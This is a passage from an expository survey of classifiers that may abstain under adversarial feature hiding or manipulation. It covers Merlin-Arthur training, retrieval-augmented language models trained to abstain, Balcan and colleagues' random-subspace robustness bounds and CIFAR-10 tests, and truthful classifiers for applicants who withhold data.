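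When "marital status" and "relationship" stayed in the data, Merlin could hide "sex" and still reach a completeness of 71 percent, mostly by showing "relationship". An entry such as "husband" is evidence of a person's sex, so Morgana cannot counter it. Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether relying on such an entry counts as discrimination.

They suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers. An auditor would test soundness with a separate Morgana and, if Arthur passed, could inspect Merlin's features for protected characteristics.

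### When Morgana misses the misleading views

The auditor's Morgana would need at least as much computing power as the company's Merlin. Morgana can't try every mask of an image, so a misleading view may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

Wäldchen and colleagues construct an extreme example. Each image in the first class has exactly k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a number s, and has a partner in the second class that contains the same k pixels and many more. Merlin shows all k non-zero pixels for an image in the first class, and any k + 1 non-zero pixels for one in the second. Arthur names the first class if the values he sees add up to s, names the second if he sees k + 1 non-zero pixels, and otherwise abstains.

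Arthur is always right when Merlin selects the pixels. To cause an error, Morgana would have to find k pixels that add up to s in an image of the second class. This is a version of the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so a practical Morgana may never succeed and measured soundness could be perfect. But such a set of pixels exists in every image of the second class, so the true robust error is 50 percent when the classes are equally common.

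Real images are unlikely to contain such a neat trap, but ordinary training can also leave Morgana too weak. Once Arthur resists most attacks, a Morgana built as a network has few successes to learn from, and its training tends to break down. If Arthur later becomes vulnerable again, the network takes time to adapt. An optimiser that starts fresh on each image finds the weakness immediately, so it measures soundness more reliably.

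A larger test set does not account for views that Morgana failed to find. It reduces just the uncertainty from the random choice of test inputs. With 10,000 inputs, that uncertainty is only about 1.5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence in Wäldchen and colleagues' theory.

### Selecting concepts instead of pixels

Merlin-Arthur classifiers that work on pixels do badly on large and varied collections of photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pixels with a shorter list of concept scores, which a separate network, fixed during training, computes from the image. For photographs, each score measures how well the image matches a phrase in a fixed vocabulary. Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 concepts to leave visible, and Arthur names a class or abstains using only the visible scores.

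The table compares this system with a pixel-based Merlin-Arthur classifier and an ordinary network that sees the whole image. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain photographs in 100 and 1,000 classes respectively. COCOLogic contains photographs classified by logical rules about the objects in them, and CLEVR-Hans7 contains computer-generated scenes in seven classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary network, accuracy (%) | Pixels, completeness (%) | Pixels, soundness (%) | Concepts, completeness (%) | Concepts, soundness (%) |
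|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 15.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 35.1 | 99.7 | 67.0 | 99.94 |
| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 42.6 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 100 |

The pixel version reached 99.7 percent soundness on ImageNet, but Arthur failed to name the right class on 65 percent of the views that Merlin had chosen to help it. A high soundness figure therefore means little without completeness. The concept version does much better on photographs, though its accuracy on ImageNet is still nine points below the ordinary network's.

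Its soundness figures apply to a narrower attack than hiding parts of a photograph, because Morgana can only hide concept scores after a network has processed the whole image to produce them. An adversary who covered part of the photograph would change the scores themselves. Morgana was also a small network trained alongside Arthur, so a separate search for each image might find more errors.

Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data. They also can't check precision directly on their photographs, because the scores are continuous and the same combination hardly ever recurs. They therefore treat the precision bound as a reason for the design and don't calculate it.

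Another experiment tested whether training against Morgana discourages shortcuts, which are features that predict the class in the training data but not elsewhere. In one version of the CLEVR-Hans scenes, a class is linked to grey cubes during training but not in the final test. When every training image contained the shortcut, the game made no consistent difference. On the scenes with three classes, accuracy on the final test was 94.2 percent with the game and 95.0 percent for a similar network trained without it. When 1 percent of the training images lacked the shortcut, accuracy was 97.1 percent with the game and 94.8 percent without it.

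A plausible reason is that Morgana needs counterexamples. If sea appears only in photographs of boats, Morgana can't show Arthur sea from a photograph of an island, so Arthur can answer "boat" whenever he sees sea without being penalised. A few photographs of islands with sea would provide those counterexamples.

### Language models that answer from documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for relevant documents and a language model answers a question from them. The model may answer even when the documents do not contain the answer. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) trains language models as Arthur to discourage this. Merlin hides text that does not help the model answer correctly, and Morgana hides text to make a wrong answer more likely. Neither adds or changes words.

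Trying every combination of sentences would take too long, so the programs hide one sentence at a time and measure how the model's answer changes. Each then hides the 60 percent of the text that best serves its purpose. This is fast, but it can miss the effect of hiding sentences together. If two sentences state the same fact, hiding either one alone has little effect, so Morgana may fail to hide both when it needs to.

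The loss for Morgana's views also differs from the original. It is the average of −log P(right answer) and −log P(reject), where "reject" means that the model abstains. This loss is smallest when the probability is split equally between the two outputs, whereas the original is zero if the model puts all its probability on either one. Deiseroth and colleagues kept the right answer as a target because Morgana sometimes leaves enough text to support it, and a model trained only to reject would learn to do so whenever text was missing.

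They tested three small models, of one to four billion parameters, on three question sets. The clearest gain was on HotpotQA, where every training question has an answer in the documents. Ordinary training on such data teaches a model always to answer, even when instructed to reject unsupported questions. Soundness was 24 to 28 percent after ordinary training and 90 to 92 percent after training with Merlin and Morgana, while completeness fell from 98 or 99 percent to between 90 and 94 percent. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly from the full text.

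On TriviaQA, where ordinary training already gave a soundness of 91 to 95 percent, the new method did not improve soundness, and for one model it fell from 92 to 85 percent. Accuracy with the full documents stayed within three points of ordinary training on all three collections.

Deiseroth and colleagues also use the precision bound to calculate how much information the model must have taken from the document. They set κ and α to about 1 without measuring either, arguing that strongly skewed data is rare in this setting and that Morgana is as powerful as Merlin. The result depends heavily on κ. With completeness and soundness both at 90 percent, the bound is 0.28 bits if κ is 1, and half that if κ is 2.

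*Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu's post for the German company Aleph Alpha, describes later work by the same group that defines soundness more strictly. Arthur must abstain on Morgana's text, and even a right answer counts as a failure, because the model may have remembered it from earlier training. That definition suits a test of whether the answer came from the document, but it is too strict for measuring robust error.

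The theorem implies that a weak Morgana can make the certified figure too high, although the post argues that it can only make it too low. A Morgana that misses misleading views makes ε_s look smaller, which raises the calculated bound. The α term should correct for this, but it can't if everyone assumes that α is 1. In the earlier example, an α of 0.2 would reduce the guaranteed information from 0.63 to 0.40 bits.

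Parcalabescu reports a further test from August 2026 on the case file for a German hydrogen pipeline. Each of 100 questions asked whether the project met a legal condition, and the file was insufficient to answer 22 of them. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained with Merlin and Morgana on other data, abstained on 20 of the 22. The same model trained without them abstained on 11. Of four leading commercial models, three abstained on 16 and one on six, although all had the same instruction to abstain when the file was insufficient. Each model answered every question only once.

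The model trained with Merlin and Morgana gave five wrong verdicts in all, and Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate system overall, gave 15. Because Opus was at least as accurate despite making ten more errors, the other model must have abstained on at least ten of the 78 questions that could be answered from the file. Its natural abstention rate on those questions was therefore at least about 13 percent.

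No adversary had removed anything from the pipeline file, so the test measures caution about ordinary gaps. The method also does not protect against false documents, because Morgana can hide sentences but never writes any. A model trained this way will treat a false statement in the file as evidence.

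## Attacks confined to a random subspace of the network's features

Merlin-Arthur training relies on a search that may miss some misleading views. Balcan and colleagues instead study an adversary simple enough that they can prove how often an attack succeeds. The adversary can move an input's representation any distance in feature space, but only along randomly drawn directions, and it hides nothing. Every classifier that must always answer does badly against this adversary, while a predictor that abstains on inputs far from its training examples can be almost safe.

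### How a tiny change becomes a huge movement

Let n be the number of dimensions of the feature space, and k the number of dimensions in which the adversary can move. For each input, the adversary is confined to a random k-dimensional subspace through the input's representation, such as a line if k is 1 or a plane if k is 2. The adversary sees this subspace and then chooses any point in it. Balcan and colleagues picture the network as squashing the small ball of permitted changes around an image into an infinitely thin and wide pancake.

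They also construct a network that behaves in this way. Every ordinary input has whole-number coordinates, and the adversary may move it by at most a quarter of a unit. The network leaves whole-number points where they are. It moves any other point x by a multiple of a large random vector w:

F(x) = x + (w · offset) × w

Here the offset is the difference between x and the nearest whole-number point, and each whole-number point has its own w.

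Suppose the input is (3, 5), w is (600, 800), and an input's true class is positive if its first coordinate is above one half. The adversary changes the 3 to 2.9. The offset is (−0.1, 0) and its dot product with w is −60, so the network adds −60w, or (−36,000, −48,000), to the point. The attacked input's true class is still positive, but the first coordinate of its representation is about −36,000, so a classifier that applied the true rule to the representation would label it negative.

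Real networks are less extreme than this model, because an adversary can move a representation only so far and the directions open to it don't form an exact subspace. Balcan and colleagues present the model as an abstraction for a designer who has already trained a network, perhaps with the usual methods for resisting attack, and finds that small changes to an image can still move its representation across the boundary between classes. They propose keeping the trained network and changing only the final step, which turns a representation into an answer.

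### Why every forced classifier fails

The shared-view argument doesn't apply to this adversary, but Balcan and colleagues prove a different impossibility theorem, which holds even if k is 1. The theorem covers any forced classifier that divides the feature space between two or more classes, any data distribution, and any small δ > 0. For at least one class, the adversary wins with probability at least 1/2 − δ on at least a fraction 1 − δ of that class's examples.

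The proof compares volumes:

1. Choose a distance b such that, for every class, at least a share 1 − δ of the examples have representations within b of the origin.
2. Draw a much larger ball around the origin, with radius R. Make R so large that if the ball moves by b, at least a share 1 − δ of its volume stays inside its old position.
3. The classifier can't abstain, so the classes divide up the whole of the large ball. At least one class fills no more than half of it. Call this class y.
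4. Take an example of class y that lies within b of the origin, and centre a second ball of radius R on it. The two balls almost coincide, so a random point in the second ball belongs to a class other than y with probability at least 1/2 − δ.
5. Picking a random point in that ball amounts to picking a random direction from the example and then a distance. With probability at least 1/2 − δ, the random direction therefore contains a point where the classifier gives a wrong answer, and the adversary moves the representation there.

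The argument does not depend on how well the network separates the classes. Even if every cat had the same representation and every dog had another, a classifier that cannot abstain would still have to label all the empty space around them. Bending the boundary away from the cats reduces the number of directions that lead from them into the region labelled "dog", but increases the number that lead from the dogs into the region labelled "cat".

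The same proof implies more than the theorem states. If a class fills a share v of the large ball, the adversary wins on nearly all of that class's examples with probability at least 1 − v − δ. The classes' shares add up to 1 and δ can be as small as we like, so with ten equally common classes the average robust error is at least 90 percent. A classifier that always gives the same answer also has a robust error of 90 percent, so no forced classifier can do better.

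The adversary can always defeat a linear classifier. Each class's score changes at a constant rate along any line, so the class with the highest score far out in one direction differs from the class with the highest score far out in the other, and at least one of them is wrong. Abstaining on points close to the boundary wouldn't help, because the adversary can continue along the line until the representation is far from the boundary.

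The theorem's main weakness is the distance it allows. In an early version of the paper, Balcan and colleagues set R to b√n/δ. With 512 dimensions and δ = 0.01, R is about 2,260 times b. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, so the proof depends mainly on movements of roughly this length. If a real network limited movements to a few times b, a forced classifier might do better than the theorem suggests.

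### Answering only near a training example

The defence finds the training example whose representation is nearest to the input's and predicts that example's class if the distance is less than a threshold τ. Otherwise it abstains. Without the threshold, this would be the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which never abstains, so the theorem would apply to it.

With the threshold, the predictor may answer only within distance τ of a training example, and it abstains in the rest of the feature space. To cause an error, the adversary has to move the representation to within τ of a training example of another class. Moving it a long way no longer helps, because the predictor abstains in almost all of the distant space.

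Suppose there is only one such training example, at distance D from the input's representation, and τ is a tenth of D. A line passes through the example's ball only if it makes an angle of less than about 5.7 degrees with the direction to the example. The probability that a random line does so is 6.4 percent in a plane, 0.5 percent in three dimensions, and about one in four billion in ten dimensions. Balcan and colleagues' calculation for the plane gives half the probability because it lets the adversary move only one way along the line.

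The probability falls so quickly because a random line in a space with many dimensions is nearly always close to perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. To align with the target direction, the line has to match it in every dimension at once. The many dimensions of a network's feature space therefore help the defender.

### The bound on robust error

A real predictor has many training examples, so the probabilities add up. Let m be the number of training examples, and r the distance from the input's representation to the nearest training example of another class. For an adversary who can move along one line, Balcan and colleagues prove that the robust error on this input, averaged over random lines, is at most

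m(τ/r)^(n−1)

With 50,000 training examples and 512 dimensions, the bound on the adversary's chance of success is about 2 × 10^−19 when τ is 0.9r and 0.9 percent when τ is 0.97r. At 0.98r it exceeds 100 percent and is useless. The threshold can therefore be close to r without giving the adversary much chance, but the guarantee disappears between 0.97r and 0.98r.

For a subspace of k dimensions, the final version of the paper, published by Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2023) as *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, gives the bound

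m(c₁τ / (r√(1 − k/n)))^(n−k) + m·c₀^(n−k)

where c₁ is a positive constant and c₀ is a constant between 0 and 1. An early version of the theorem mentioned c₀ but left the second term out of the formula.

The proof builds the adversary's subspace one direction at a time and tracks the distance to the other class's training example, measured only perpendicular to the directions already chosen. This distance shrinks as the subspace grows. After k steps it is typically r√(1 − k/n), which explains the square root in the formula. The second term covers the rare cases in which the distance shrinks much more than usual.

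In 512 dimensions, a random line typically passes no closer than 0.999r to a given training example at distance r. A random 100-dimensional subspace typically comes within 0.90r, and a 200-dimensional one within 0.78r. The designer needs a smaller threshold as k increases, and when k equals n the adversary can reach every point. The proof doesn't give values for c₁ or c₀, so nobody can use this formula to certify a particular network against an attack in more than one dimension.

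Because of the factor m, more training data can make the predictor easier to attack. With exponentially many training examples, their balls could cover the whole sphere of radius r around an input, so that every line through the input would hit a ball of the wrong class. In that case, Balcan and colleagues suggest using a random sample of the training data, and they note that a method based on how densely each class fills a region would be better than nearest neighbours.

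### How much ordinary data the predictor can answer

The natural abstention rate is low only if most ordinary inputs land within τ of a training example, which depends on how the network arranges its data.

Balcan and colleagues give a condition based on clusters. Suppose that N balls of radius τ/2 together contain at least a share 1 − δ of the data, and that each ball contains at least a share β. If the number of training examples satisfies

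m ≥ (1/β) ln(N/γ)

then, with probability at least 1 − γ, the predictor abstains on at most a share δ of ordinary inputs.

Each training example misses a particular ball with probability at most 1 − β, so all m examples miss it with probability at most e^(−βm). When m is large enough, every ball probably contains at least one example. Two points in a ball of radius τ/2 are at most τ apart, so any input in one of the balls is then close enough to a training example to get an answer. With 100 balls that each hold 1 percent of the data, about 920 training examples are enough for a 99 percent chance that every ball contains one.

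Their other condition doesn't mention clusters. It uses the doubling dimension, a measure of how quickly the amount of data in a ball grows with its radius. Data have doubling dimension d if doubling the radius of any ball multiplies the share of data inside it by at most 2^d. If D is now the greatest distance between any two representations, the predictor has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never abstaining on ordinary inputs when

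m ≥ (2D/τ)^d × (d ln(4D/τ) + ln(1/δ))

Suppose D is five times τ and δ is 0.01. If d is 2, about 1,060 training examples are enough. If d is 10, the formula requires more than 300 billion. The defence therefore works best when the feature space has many dimensions but the data occupy only a thin or tightly clustered part of it. The many dimensions make the adversary's random directions miss, and a modest number of training examples can cover the small region the data occupy.

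An invented dataset meets both requirements. It has one small ball of data on each axis of the feature space, at distance 1 from the origin, and each ball contains a single class. With 512 dimensions, about 5,550 training examples give a 99 percent chance that every ball contains at least one, in which case the predictor answers on all ordinary inputs. If τ is below one third, the balls are far enough apart that the robust error against an attack along one line is practically zero.

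### Removing training examples close to another class

The bound is useless for an input that has a training example of another class nearby. This can happen if a photograph was mislabelled or if the network maps it close to photographs of another class. For example, the predictor may output "dog" anywhere within distance τ of a single example labelled "dog" among the cats, so every cat close to that region is easy to attack.

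The algorithm therefore first deletes every training example that lies within a distance σ of an example of another class. This removes the stray dog and the cats next to it, so the predictor is likely to abstain in that region, where it would otherwise have been unreliable. Setting σ too high deletes too many examples and makes the predictor worse.

Balcan and colleagues prove a second bound for this version, in which σ + τ/2 replaces r and the number of balls needed to cover the remaining data replaces m. The bound also adds the share of inputs that fall outside those balls. It assumes that τ is much smaller than σ, but their experiments gave the best results when the two were equal. At that setting the argument guarantees no protection for the worst-placed inputs, because an input just outside the gap may already be close enough to the other class for the adversary to succeed. The support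 for using equal values therefore comes from the experiments, not from this theorem.

### Choosing the threshold

Raising τ can only increase the robust error, and it can only reduce the natural abstention rate. To balance the two, Balcan and colleagues adapt Chow's rule by minimising

robust error + c × natural abstention rate

where c is the penalty for an abstention. If c is 0.5, two extra percentage points of abstention cost as much as one extra point of robust error.

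For a single set of test inputs, the abstention rate changes only when τ passes the distance between a test input and its nearest training example, so 1,000 test inputs give at most 1,000 thresholds to compare. A designer who only wants to keep abstention below a fixed limit, such as 5 percent, can sort these distances and pick the smallest threshold that meets the limit, without calculating robust error.

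Choosing one threshold for a series of related tasks is harder when the later tasks are unknown. Balcan and colleagues use an algorithm that first gives every threshold in a range equal weight. For each new batch of inputs, it picks a threshold at random in proportion to the weights. It then calculates how well every threshold would have done on the batch and increases the weights of the better ones by more than the others.

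Balcan and colleagues prove that this method's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed threshold by an amount that grows roughly as the square root of the number of batches, so the average excess per batch roughly halves each time the number of batches quadruples. The proof requires the data to be spread smoothly enough that the sudden changes in the abstention rate don't cluster around one threshold. It also requires the thresholds to be small compared with the distance between classes, and the algorithm to be able to evaluate every threshold after each batch, including those it didn't use. The robust error is usually too difficult to calculate exactly, so they prove a similar result for an estimate based on a sample of random subspaces.

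The best threshold depends on the data in ways that are hard to guess. In one example, two classes lie on short, widely separated line segments in a plane. As the number of training examples m increases, the best threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to (log m)/m, because the examples lie closer together and smaller balls can cover the segments. If there are very few examples and the penalty for abstaining is low enough, the best threshold is zero, which means the predictor always abstains.

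The paper also describes a version in which each training example has its own threshold. The designer splits the training data into two parts and gives each example in the first part a threshold equal to its distance from the nearest example of another class in the second. The proof for this version bounds errors only on ordinary inputs. It also requires the second part to be 100 times the size of the first for a 90 percent chance of keeping the probability of such errors below 10 percent.

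### Tests on CIFAR-10

For their experiments, Balcan and colleagues needed a network that puts images of the same class close together. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to matching images and different ones to the rest. In the supervised version, images match if they have the same class. The self-supervised version uses no labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and treats them as a match.

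Both versions used ResNet-18 and produced 512-dimensional representations. The nearest training image was of the same class for 94.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images after supervised training and 84.5 percent after self-supervised training.

The attack moved each test representation along one random line. For every training example of a wrong class, a program found the point on the line closest to that example. If an example of the true class was closer to that point, the program searched the rest of the line for places where the wrong-class example was nearest. Balcan and colleagues prove that this procedure finds an error whenever the line contains one, so the measured robust error is exact for the lines they sampled.

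The linear classifiers had a robust error of 100 percent, as the geometry implies. On unattacked images, their error rates were only 5.6 percent with supervised training and 8.9 percent with self-supervised training. The table shows the results for the predictor that can abstain.

| τ | σ | Supervised, robust error (%) | Supervised, natural abstention (%) | Self-supervised, robust error (%) | Self-supervised, natural abstention (%) |
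|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0.0 | 40.7 | 2.2 |
| 3.0 | 2.7 | 18.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 12.9 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 33.4 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 28.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 22.0 | 0.1 | 17.7 | 29.9 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 49.9 |

With the threshold alone (τ = 3.0), the supervised predictor answered on practically all ordinary images, but the adversary could still cause an error on 60.5 percent of them. Deleting training examples close to another class cut this robust error to 2.8 percent and made the predictor abstain on 10.6 percent of ordinary images. The self-supervised predictor had a lower robust error of 1.2 percent, but it abstained on a third of ordinary images.

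If abstentions and errors count equally, the best supervised setting is in the last row of the table, where the two figures add up to 8.1 percent. On unattacked images, this predictor was wrong 4.1 percent of the time and abstained 3.3 percent of the time, so it was correct 92.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.4 percent for the linear classifier. It therefore lost about two points of ordinary accuracy but reduced robust error from 100 percent to 4.8 percent.

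The attack accounted for only 0.7 points of the remaining 4.8 percent robust error, since the predictor got the other 4.1 percent wrong with no adversary present. For the self-supervised predictor with both settings at 3.0, the attack added 0.1 points to an ordinary error rate of 1.1 percent. These small increases fit the bound, which is tiny unless an input already lies about as close to another class as the threshold allows.

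The adversary can still make the predictor abstain on every input by moving it far enough, because any line eventually leaves all the balls around the training examples.

### Attacks with more dimensions

The exact attack is slow when the adversary can move in many dimensions, so Balcan and colleagues used a simpler one for subspaces of up to 200 dimensions. For each training example, it tries only the point of the subspace closest to that example. The table shows how often this attack caused an error with the supervised network.

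| Dimensions of the attack | No threshold (%) | τ = 1.0 (%) | τ = 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 15.5 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 28.3 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 99.3 | 25.3 | 14.2 |

Errors became more common as the subspace grew, and smaller thresholds reduced them, as the theory predicts. At 200 dimensions the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier was wrong almost every time, while the predictor with a threshold of 0.8 was wrong on about one image in seven.

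The simpler attack misses many errors when the threshold is large. It caused errors on only 6.5 percent of images when the classifier had no threshold and the attack had one dimension, although Balcan and colleagues report that the exact attack almost always succeeds in that case. The simpler attack stays close to the training examples, but a classifier with no threshold also answers far away from all of them, where it is easiest to defeat. Balcan and colleagues consider the simpler attack a good approximation for small thresholds, but even then its figures are lower bounds on the robust error.

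These tests also omit the natural abstention rate. They report only how often the predictor abstained on images that the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier gets wrong, which was 12.3 percent of the time with a threshold of 1.0 and 59.6 percent with a threshold of 0.8. A high rate on these images is desirable, since the answers would have been wrong, but it doesn't show how many correct answers the predictor withheld. With self-supervised training and a threshold of 0.8, the predictor abstained on all of those images and was wrong on only 1.4 percent of images under the 200-dimensional attack, but it may have achieved this by abstaining on nearly everything.

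### When the adversary chooses the direction

Balcan and colleagues extend the guarantee to an adversary whose subspace comes from an uneven distribution, provided that no subspace is too heavily favoured. If the probability density never exceeds κ, the bound on robust error grows in proportion to κ. Since the original bound can be as small as 10^−19, it can remain small even when the distribution moderately favours some directions.

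Protection against random directions does not extend to an adversary who can choose the direction, as one who hides features can. Suppose a network has 512 features that are each 0 or 1, and an input differs from a training example of another class in only one feature, which is 1 in the input and 0 in the example. The distance between them is 1. With a threshold of 0.1, a random line through the input has practically no chance of coming close enough to that example. But an adversary who can set a feature to zero, as in Globerson and Roweis's attack, can choose the one that differs and move the input exactly onto the example. The predictor then gives the wrong class instead of abstaining, because the distance is zero.

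The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to chosen features either. Balcan and colleagues give an example with three features in which every positive input is at (1, 1, 1) and every negative one is at (−1, −1, −1). The adversary may change one feature by any amount. A forced classifier that takes a majority vote of the three signs is always right, because the other two signs stay correct. Classifiers that vote over parts of the input are protected by the same redundancy. But moving along a random line changes all three features, and moving far enough in one of its two directions makes at least two of the signs wrong.

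Covering part of an image affects the representation less directly, since the network processes the remaining pixels before producing it. If each mask moved the representation in its own random direction, the designer could multiply the bound for one direction by the number of masks. With τ at half of r and 512 dimensions, that bound is m/2^511. Multiplying it by the 3,432 masks of a census record would make no practical difference, but multiplying it by the 2^784 masks of an MNIST image would make it useless.

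There is also little reason to expect masks to act like random directions. Hiding the left half of an 8 makes it look like half of a 3, so a good network should move its representation towards the 3s. The predictor may still abstain, because half a digit could be far from every complete digit in the training data. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so a designer would have to test it with an adversary who searches for the worst mask.

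The same concern applies to small changes spread over a whole image. The CIFAR-10 experiments moved representations directly along random lines in the feature space, without altering any photographs. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, six times the number of dimensions in its representation, so counting dimensions doesn't rule out that small changes to the photograph could move the representation in every direction. An adversary who adjusts the pixels to bring the representation close to a chosen training example isn't following a random line. The experiments support the theory of random subspaces, but they don't measure how well the defence resists that kind of attack.

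Random directions may better describe manipulation by people who don't know exactly how a classifier uses their data. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a public rating that sorts companies into good and bad employers. The rating might use the ratio of managers to other staff, which a company can change as much as it likes by changing job titles but not pay or responsibilities. The raters don't know how such changes affect a company's position in the feature space, and have to publish the rating system before they see any manipulation.

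If the system must rate every company, then for at least one class, a manipulation in a random direction has a good chance of success. A system that may decline to rate a company that looks too unlike its known examples is safe against most low-dimensional manipulations, but the exceptions could be serious. If every company can change the same few quantities, and those changes happen to make bad employers look like good ones, many of them could cheat the system at once, even though the average success rate over all possible directions is very low.

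## Applicants who withhold unfavourable information

Applicants for university places, loans or insurance can often leave out information that would count against them. This is the hiding form of a feature-restriction attack, except that the adversary is the applicant and wants one particular answer. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, designed classifiers for this situation. In their model, every applicant wants label 1 ("accept") and may drop any features before the classifier receives the rest.

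The paper's main example is admission to American colleges. Most of them require a score from at least one of two entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take both and report only the better result, and a college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only one. If scores never went missing for innocent reasons, the college could reject every incomplete application, and nobody would gain by hiding a score.

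### An example with one optional exam

Suppose a college has a compulsory exam and an optional one, and rejects everyone who does badly in the compulsory exam. These are the 100 applicants who did well in it:

| Optional exam | Applicants | Qualified | Best answer if everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| High mark | 40 | 36 | Accept |
| Low mark | 30 | 8 | Reject |
| Not taken | 30 | 20 | Accept |

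With honest applicants, the answers in the last column lead to 4 + 8 + 10 = 22 mistakes. But once applicants know the rule, the 30 with low marks withhold their marks. The college then accepts all 100 applicants, 36 of whom are unqualified.

Low scorers who hide their marks now look the same as people who never took the exam, so a forced classifier has to treat both groups alike. Accepting them all leads to 36 mistakes and rejecting them all leads to 4 + 8 + 20 = 32, so the college does best to accept only applicants who report a high optional mark. Nobody gains by hiding a mark under this rule, but it rejects 20 qualified people who never took the optional exam.

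### Truthful classifiers and the revelation principle

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if revealing more never lowers the label, meaning that f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever an applicant with features x could present x′ by dropping some of them. Accepting only applicants who report a high optional mark is truthful, and so is accepting everyone. The rule that works best for honest applicants is not truthful, because it rejects applicants who report a low mark and accepts those who report none.

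A designer can ignore all other classifiers because of the revelation principle, a result from the economics of designing rules for self-interested people. For any classifier f, define a new one by

f′(x) = max f(x′), over every x′ that an applicant with x could present

The new classifier gives each applicant the best label they could have obtained from f by hiding features, so the outcomes are the same. It is also truthful, because an applicant with x who can present x′ can also present anything that someone starting from x′ could, so their best label is at least as good. In the example, this turns the rule for honest applicants into the rule that accepts everyone, with the same 36 mistakes.

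The proof assumes that an applicant who can drop one feature and then another can drop both. That assumption fails if each person may hide only one mark. Suppose the college wants to accept people with at most one low mark and reject those with two. It can do so by accepting only applications that show no low marks, since people with one will hide it and people with two can't hide both. A truthful classifier would have to accept applications that show one low mark, which people with two could submit by hiding one. The principle therefore doesn't apply to adversaries with a limited number of deletions, such as the one Globerson and Roweis studied.

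### Three ways to build a truthful classifier

The first of the paper's three methods, MINCUT, finds the truthful classifier with the fewest mistakes when the designer knows how common each kind of application is and how often it comes from a qualified person. It represents every possible application as a point in a network between a source and a sink. Accepting an application means cutting its link to the source, which has a weight equal to the share of unqualified people who submit it. Rejecting it means cutting its link to the sink, which has a weight equal to the share of qualified people who submit it. Other links, which cannot be cut, prevent the method from rejecting an application while accepting a version of it with features removed. Standard algorithms quickly find the set of cuts with the lowest total weight that separates the source from the sink.

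In practice, the designer has only a sample of applications. If features can take any value in a range, a new application will rarely match one in the sample, so MINCUT cannot label it reliably. Sorting the values into a few bands reduces this problem.

The second method, Hill-Climbing, uses a panel of simpler classifiers. Each uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who doesn't supply all of them. The system accepts an applicant if any member of the panel does, and hiding a feature can only reduce the number of members that might accept. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier is equivalent to a panel of this kind. To train the panel, they update each member in turn on the applicants whom all the others reject, and stop when the total number of mistakes no longer falls. With k features there are 2^k possible feature sets, but they use only a few because a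 large panel may fit the training data too closely.

The third method adapts logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and accepts if the total is high enough. The method scales every feature to be zero or more, counts a missing feature as zero, and resets any negative weight to zero after each training step, so dropping a feature can never raise the total. A feature that counts against an applicant, such as debt, would get no weight under this rule, so the designer replaces it with a reversed copy that is high when debt is low. Splitting the feature into bands instead, each with its own weight, worked better in the experiments.

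### Tests on credit applications

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested these methods on credit records from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They balanced each dataset so that guessing would be right half the time, and deleted a fifth of all feature values at random to simulate data missing for innocent reasons. They then measured accuracy with honest applicants and with applicants who withheld information whenever doing so would improve their result.

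The table compares the adapted logistic regression with an ordinary version that replaces each missing value with the feature's average or most common value. Both used all the available features, sorted into bands.

| Dataset | Ordinary, honest applicants (%) | Ordinary, strategic applicants (%) | Truthful, either kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9 | 72.3 | 80.5 |
| Germany | 65.9 | 55.4 | 65.3 |
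| Poland | 78.3 | 50.3 | 77.3 |
| Taiwan | 69.7 | 50.1 | 66.7 |

When applicants hid information strategically, the ordinary classifier did no better than guessing on two of the four datasets. The truthful version scored 0.4 to 3 points lower than the ordinary one on honest applicants, a small loss in exchange for removing the incentive to hide.

The other methods were less consistent. With only four features and no bands, MINCUT scored 50.1 percent on the Polish data and the adapted logistic regression scored 49.9 percent on the Taiwanese data. Bands raised these figures to 69.2 and 64.6 percent. Hill-Climbing was the most reliable method with four features. Training a separate ordinary model for each combination of available features worked well with honest applicants but badly with strategic ones, who could choose among many models and needed acceptance from only one. This method's accuracy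 on the Australian data fell from 80.8 to 54.5 percent.

Filling in missing values with averages sometimes worked about as well as the truthful methods. With four features on the Australian data, it scored 79.1 percent against strategic applicants, compared with 79.2 percent for Hill-Climbing. The average values there happened to count against applicants, so applicants had little reason to leave anything out.

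These tests assume that applicants know the classifier and always choose the best features to hide. The innocent gaps were also random, but in real applications they may be concentrated in particular groups.

### Why silence can reveal everything

Economists had already studied what happens when a decision-maker assumes the worst about missing information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or make a vague statement, but can't lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty.

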